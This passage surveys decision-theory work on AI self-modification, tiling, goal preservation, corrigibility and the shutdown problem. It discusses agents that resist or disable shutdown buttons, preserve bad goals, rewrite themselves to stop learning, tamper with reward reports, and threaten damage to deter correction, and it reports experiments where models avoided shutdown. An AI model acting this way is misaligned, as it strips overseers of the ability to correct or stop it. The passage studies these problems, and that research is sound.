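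In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski counts the need for a prior as a drawback of UDT. An EDT agent needs only its current beliefs, and a CDT agent needs those and some causal information. A UDT agent also needs a set of original beliefs, which the decision problem does not supply, and it is unclear which mathematical truths these should include.

### What counts as an observation

UDT assigns a response to each possible observation, but an agent that thinks for an hour about a single photograph may change its mind several times without observing anything new. Demski and colleagues therefore propose treating the agent's complete list of probabilities as its observation. A policy then assigns an action to each list the agent might reach.

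On any day, an inductor has meaningful prices for only finitely many sentences. A sentence listing all those prices would be far longer than any of those sentences, so the inductor has no sensible probability for what UDT has to average over.

Sam Eisenstat suggested a way to assign probabilities to these long sentences so that each day's change in prices amounts to learning what the new price list is. He mainly requires today's price of a sentence to equal the probability-weighted average of its possible prices tomorrow. For instance, a sentence might cost 50 cents today if its price tomorrow is equally likely to be 30 or 70 cents.

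The requirement is too weak to guarantee sensible beliefs. An inductor that is certain tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's also satisfies it, even though it has then ruled out any change that does occur. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further constraints would be enough to adapt UDT 1.0 to this setting. One is that an agent confident that every x has some property should be equally confident about each particular x, even in very long sentences. There is no tiling theorem for such an agent yet.

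### An attempt to replace omniscience with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* attempts to prove one. It is unsigned and undated, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it dates from then or later. It appears on the website of a mathematics doctoral student who calls himself Ed and lists a paper on "cyclic ablation". Eduard Kapelko wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), so he is very probably the author.

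The first step is sound and useful. It weakens Faith in Joint Argmax by letting the agent underestimate its later choice by up to some amount ε. This adds ε to line 4 of the proof, which stays unchanged through the remaining lines, so a rewrite can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. If the agent at the buttons is 95 percent sure that it will press green later, pressing green now is worth $9.50 and the rewrite $10, so the agent will leave itself alone if rewriting costs more than 50 cents.

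Small doubts about two other assumptions, Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, also have only a limited effect. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, and the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it will not follow its own rule later, whichever action it is considering now. This doubt can make a rewrite look better by at most 0.02.

Under certain conditions, such errors disappear with experience. As the agent faces the same kind of decision round after round, it learns what each pair of responses is worth, and the amount by which it prefers a rewrite, averaged over all rounds so far, shrinks to zero.

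An average of zero is a weak guarantee for an agent that can change itself permanently. Suppose the agent strongly prefers a rewrite only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By round 10,000, those make up just 1 percent of rounds, and the percentage keeps falling toward zero. But if the rewrite is permanent, it replaces the original agent in round 1.

The conditions are also restrictive. In the basic version, the agent's two responses must be statistically independent, which is unlikely when both come from the same code. One action must also be best now whatever the agent does later, which excludes the button problem, where the best choice on one turn depends on the choice on the other. The text also gives a weaker alternative that drops independence, but it still requires the action the agent chooses to be best whatever the agent does later, so this version excludes the button problem too.

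Some steps of the proof are doubtful. It relies on coherence constraints that Demski and colleagues only conjectured to be sufficient. The basic version also appears to assume that the agent learns the value of every pair of responses, although it gets evidence only about the pairs it tries. Finally, the argument does not establish the claim that the learning condition is necessary as well as sufficient. An agent that misjudged the rewrite and the ordinary action by the same amount would have no preference for rewriting, however badly it had learned.

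A deeper problem is that the agent uses the prices from a single round to select both responses, so the later response doesn't draw on anything the agent has learned since. This is close to UDT 1.1, where the agent makes no separate later decision that it would have to trust.

The last version drops the restrictions on payoffs and requires exploration instead. The agent commits to trying every pair of responses infinitely often, but ever more rarely, so that the trials' effect on its average payoff shrinks to zero. The proof relies on this exploration, although the argument in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* failed if the agent explored. The agent would eventually learn that pressing green twice pays $10, if the average payoff of each pair stays the same over time. At a power station, however, it would also have to keep trying the pairs of responses that wreck the plant.

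## Why a stable agent need not be a safe one

An agent can meet every condition for tiling and still do harm. Suppose the designers of a power station's agent want it to "produce as much electricity as possible without damaging the plant", but leave out the last four words when they specify its goal. The agent will overload the generators whenever that yields more electricity. The theorem that an updateless agent has no strict preference for rewriting itself still applies, because the utility in the proof can be any function of the outcome. A successor that protected the plant would produce less electricity, so the agent would reject it and preserve the designers' mistake.

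Demski and colleagues separate the two issues by distinguishing four directions of trust:

- AI to AI: would an AI leave its later versions and other successors unmodified? The Löbian obstacle is a problem of this kind.
- Agent to agent: does a way of choosing endorse itself? This is a general test of rationality, which CDT fails in Newcomb's problem.
- Human to AI: would people who built an AI to a given design have reason to wish they had built something else? The agent at the power station fails here.
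- AI to human: would an AI let people carry out their own decisions, including a decision to change it or shut it down?

Progress on trust between AIs can make it harder for an AI to trust humans in this sense, because an agent that protects its goal from its own careless rewrites has the same reason to protect that goal from changes by its designers.

### When an agent changes its own goal

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if its later versions share it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts this argument into a formal model and shows where it fails. In the model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step.

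Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose the agent wins half its games, a win is worth 1, and each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Keeping its goal is then worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5. After the change, every move would have the same utility to the agent, so suppose it plays at random and wins only 5 percent of its games.

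Whether the agent types the command depends on how it evaluates the future. A hedonistic agent judges each later outcome by the utility function it will have at that point. Ignorant and realistic agents both judge by their present utility function, but an ignorant agent predicts its later moves as if it could not change itself, while a realistic agent correctly predicts how its changed self would play.

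| Agent | Judges later games by | Expects later moves from | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goal | Its present policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its future policy | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent sees no difference between typing it and not typing it, so it might type it by accident or damage its own circuits. The realistic agent does not change its goal.

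Everitt and colleagues proved that this holds in general. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt the constant utility function, and an ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications. A realistic agent installs only policies that act optimally by the agent's original utility function, at least in the situations that arise. An agent that predicted its changed behaviour correctly but judged that behaviour by its future utility function would fail as the hedonistic agent does. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function.

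"Harmless" means harmless to the original goal. The model also leaves out the difficulties that Löb's theorem and decision theory raise. The agent knows what every modification would do, so it never has to trust a successor it cannot predict. The environment responds only to the agent's outward actions, which excludes a Newcomb predictor who reads the agent's code. Under these assumptions, a realistic agent keeps whatever goal it started with, but it might still tamper with the chess program to make it report a win after every game.

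Everitt and colleagues list several ways a stable agent can be unsafe. If the designers specified the goal incorrectly, the agent will resist their attempts to change it. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning, because it judges the future by its current utility function. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, since exploration usually lowers expected utility. Everitt and colleagues also point out that protecting an agent from its own rewrites achieves little if its goal was bad to begin with.

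According to *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, there is evidence that trained models sometimes consider how their present behaviour will affect later checkpoints, the versions of a model that further training produces. In some cases they describe these as future versions of themselves. A model that reasoned this way to protect its goal could preserve a bad goal as easily as a good one. But this behaviour does not test the theorems, which concern agents that have a definite utility function and choose their own modifications. A trained model may have no such function, and the training process makes the changes.

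### An agent that accepts correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build an agent with no incentive to resist its programmers. They call an agent corrigible if it does at least the following:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
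- It preserves their ability to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds successors, which means that its successors must be corrigible too.

The last condition requires corrigibility itself to tile, so the problem combines AI-to-human with AI-to-AI trust.

Penalties for deception are not a satisfactory solution, because they give the agent a reason to look for tricks that its definition of "deception" misses. Soares and colleagues compare adding such penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster to stop it from burning bread.

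"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a small version of the problem, in which an agent should pursue a normal goal until someone presses a shutdown button and then shut down. A simple design gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after a press. Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 and the chance of a press is one half. If the shutdown reward is 2, the agent gets 6 on average by leaving the button alone. If disabling the button reduces the agent's total by 1, it gets 9 by doing so, and therefore disables it. If the reward is 20, the agent would rather have someone press the button, and might behave alarmingly to make that happen. Only a reward of 10 removes both incentives, and the right reward changes as the agent's prospects change.

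Utility indifference, a method devised by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically. Let N be the utility of the normal goal and S the utility of shutting down properly. If someone presses the button after action a, the agent receives S plus the correction

f(a) = E(N | no press, a) − E(S | press, a).

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no reason to spend resources making a press more or less likely. Arbital's *Utility indifference* calls the aim a "reflectively consistent off-switch", one that the AI prefers to keep even when it can modify itself.

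This version of the method does not achieve that aim. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. If the machines obey the shutdown button, N is 99 and S is 0. If they ignore it, the agent saves a little time, so N is 100, but the machines keep running after a press, so S is −1,000. The correction added to S is 99 in the first case and 1,100 in the second, so after a press the agent receives 99 if the machines obey and 100 if they don't. It therefore writes software that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will not set back its normal goal even slightly to keep its successors under control.

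### Having no preference about shutdown

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that do not assume the agent maximises expected utility. The first concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press, it tries to prevent one, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it tries to cause one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by predicting its own next choice, and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such.

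An agent with no preference either way would escape this result, but the second theorem shows that a small change can easily end this lack of preference if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley's example is an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer in a life of given length. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long life, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 3 in a long one, the prospect of a fourth fact in the long life is enough to make it resist shutdown.

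The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the shutdown button. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, and finding nothing before shutdown makes no difference to it. It will then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. A less patient agent would sacrifice less, but an impatient agent is of little use.

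One way to avoid this problem is to give up completeness. A person might have no preference between a holiday in the mountains and one by the sea, and still have none if the mountain hotel becomes a dollar cheaper. Similarly, an agent could have preferences only between lives of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way while collecting coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose almost at random between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever length they chose.

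Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent extends the game and gets 100. He compares the trained agent to someone who reasons that he is better off not paying tax whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

Another gap is that the agent's preferences about how long it runs do not determine whether it will build a successor that people can shut down. If a successor without a shutdown button would collect more coins in a game of any given length, the agent has a reason to build it.

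Thorstad also questions how much the first theorem shows about real danger, because nobody in its setting has asked the agent to shut down. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, and an agent that cares about people's wishes might then prefer to comply. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

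This is a fair criticism of predicting catastrophe from the theorem alone, but it assumes that the agent's goal gives weight to the request. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

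The experimental evidence that Thorstad reviews is mixed. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. No model in Schlatter and colleagues' test could have done serious harm by carrying on.

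### Whether FDT or UDT would help

None of these theorems shows whether an agent that uses FDT or UDT is easier to correct. Thornley's first theorem does not directly cover an agent that selects a whole policy in advance, because the theorem assumes that the agent takes its predicted next choice as given. But if nobody is predicting the agent's behaviour, the policy that best serves its goal will still include disabling the shutdown button whenever the agent expects to achieve more by staying on.

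Another fault in utility indifference is that it can lead an agent to arrange its own shutdown. Suppose the agent's normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and E(N | no press) rises to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if pressing the button could prevent tails. Soares and colleagues liken this to evidential decision theory and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it, but they leave the details open.

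Switching the agent to FDT would not be enough, because the fault is in the correction f, which is part of its utility function. The designers could instead compensate the agent for what it would have received on the same toss if nobody had pressed the button. On tails this amount is 0, so building the arm would be worth 5, the same as watching. This counterfactual is about a physical button, so it avoids FDT's unsolved problem of working out what would follow if a function had a different output.

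A better argument for FDT comes from Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose designers run an agent only if they predict that it will accept shutdown, and their predictions are right 95 percent of the time. By the agent's own goal, running and resisting shutdown is worth 100, running and accepting it is worth 60, and never running is worth 0. An FDT agent compares:

- accepting shutdown: 0.95 × 60 = 57
- resisting shutdown: 0.05 × 100 = 5

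The FDT agent accepts correction even once it is running, because the designers' prediction depended on the same decision function. A CDT agent that is already running compares 60 for accepting with 100 for resisting, and resists. But the FDT agent would also resist if the designers' predictions were right less than 62.5 percent of the time, and this reason for accepting doesn't apply to a kind of correction they never tried to predict.

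The ability to keep promises also makes threats credible. Demski and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, in which each side deters an attack by promising to retaliate. CDT and EDT agents cannot credibly make this promise if retaliating would harm them, because they would see no point in it once the attack had happened. A UDT agent would retaliate if its original beliefs implied that this was the best policy. If it had a bad goal, it might adopt a policy of causing damage whenever someone tried to correct it, hoping that people would foresee this and leave it alone, and it would carry out the threat if they tried anyway.

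An agent gains nothing from a policy of resisting correction to deter its designers if they would go ahead whatever they predicted. The designers could therefore remove this incentive by credibly committing to the correction.
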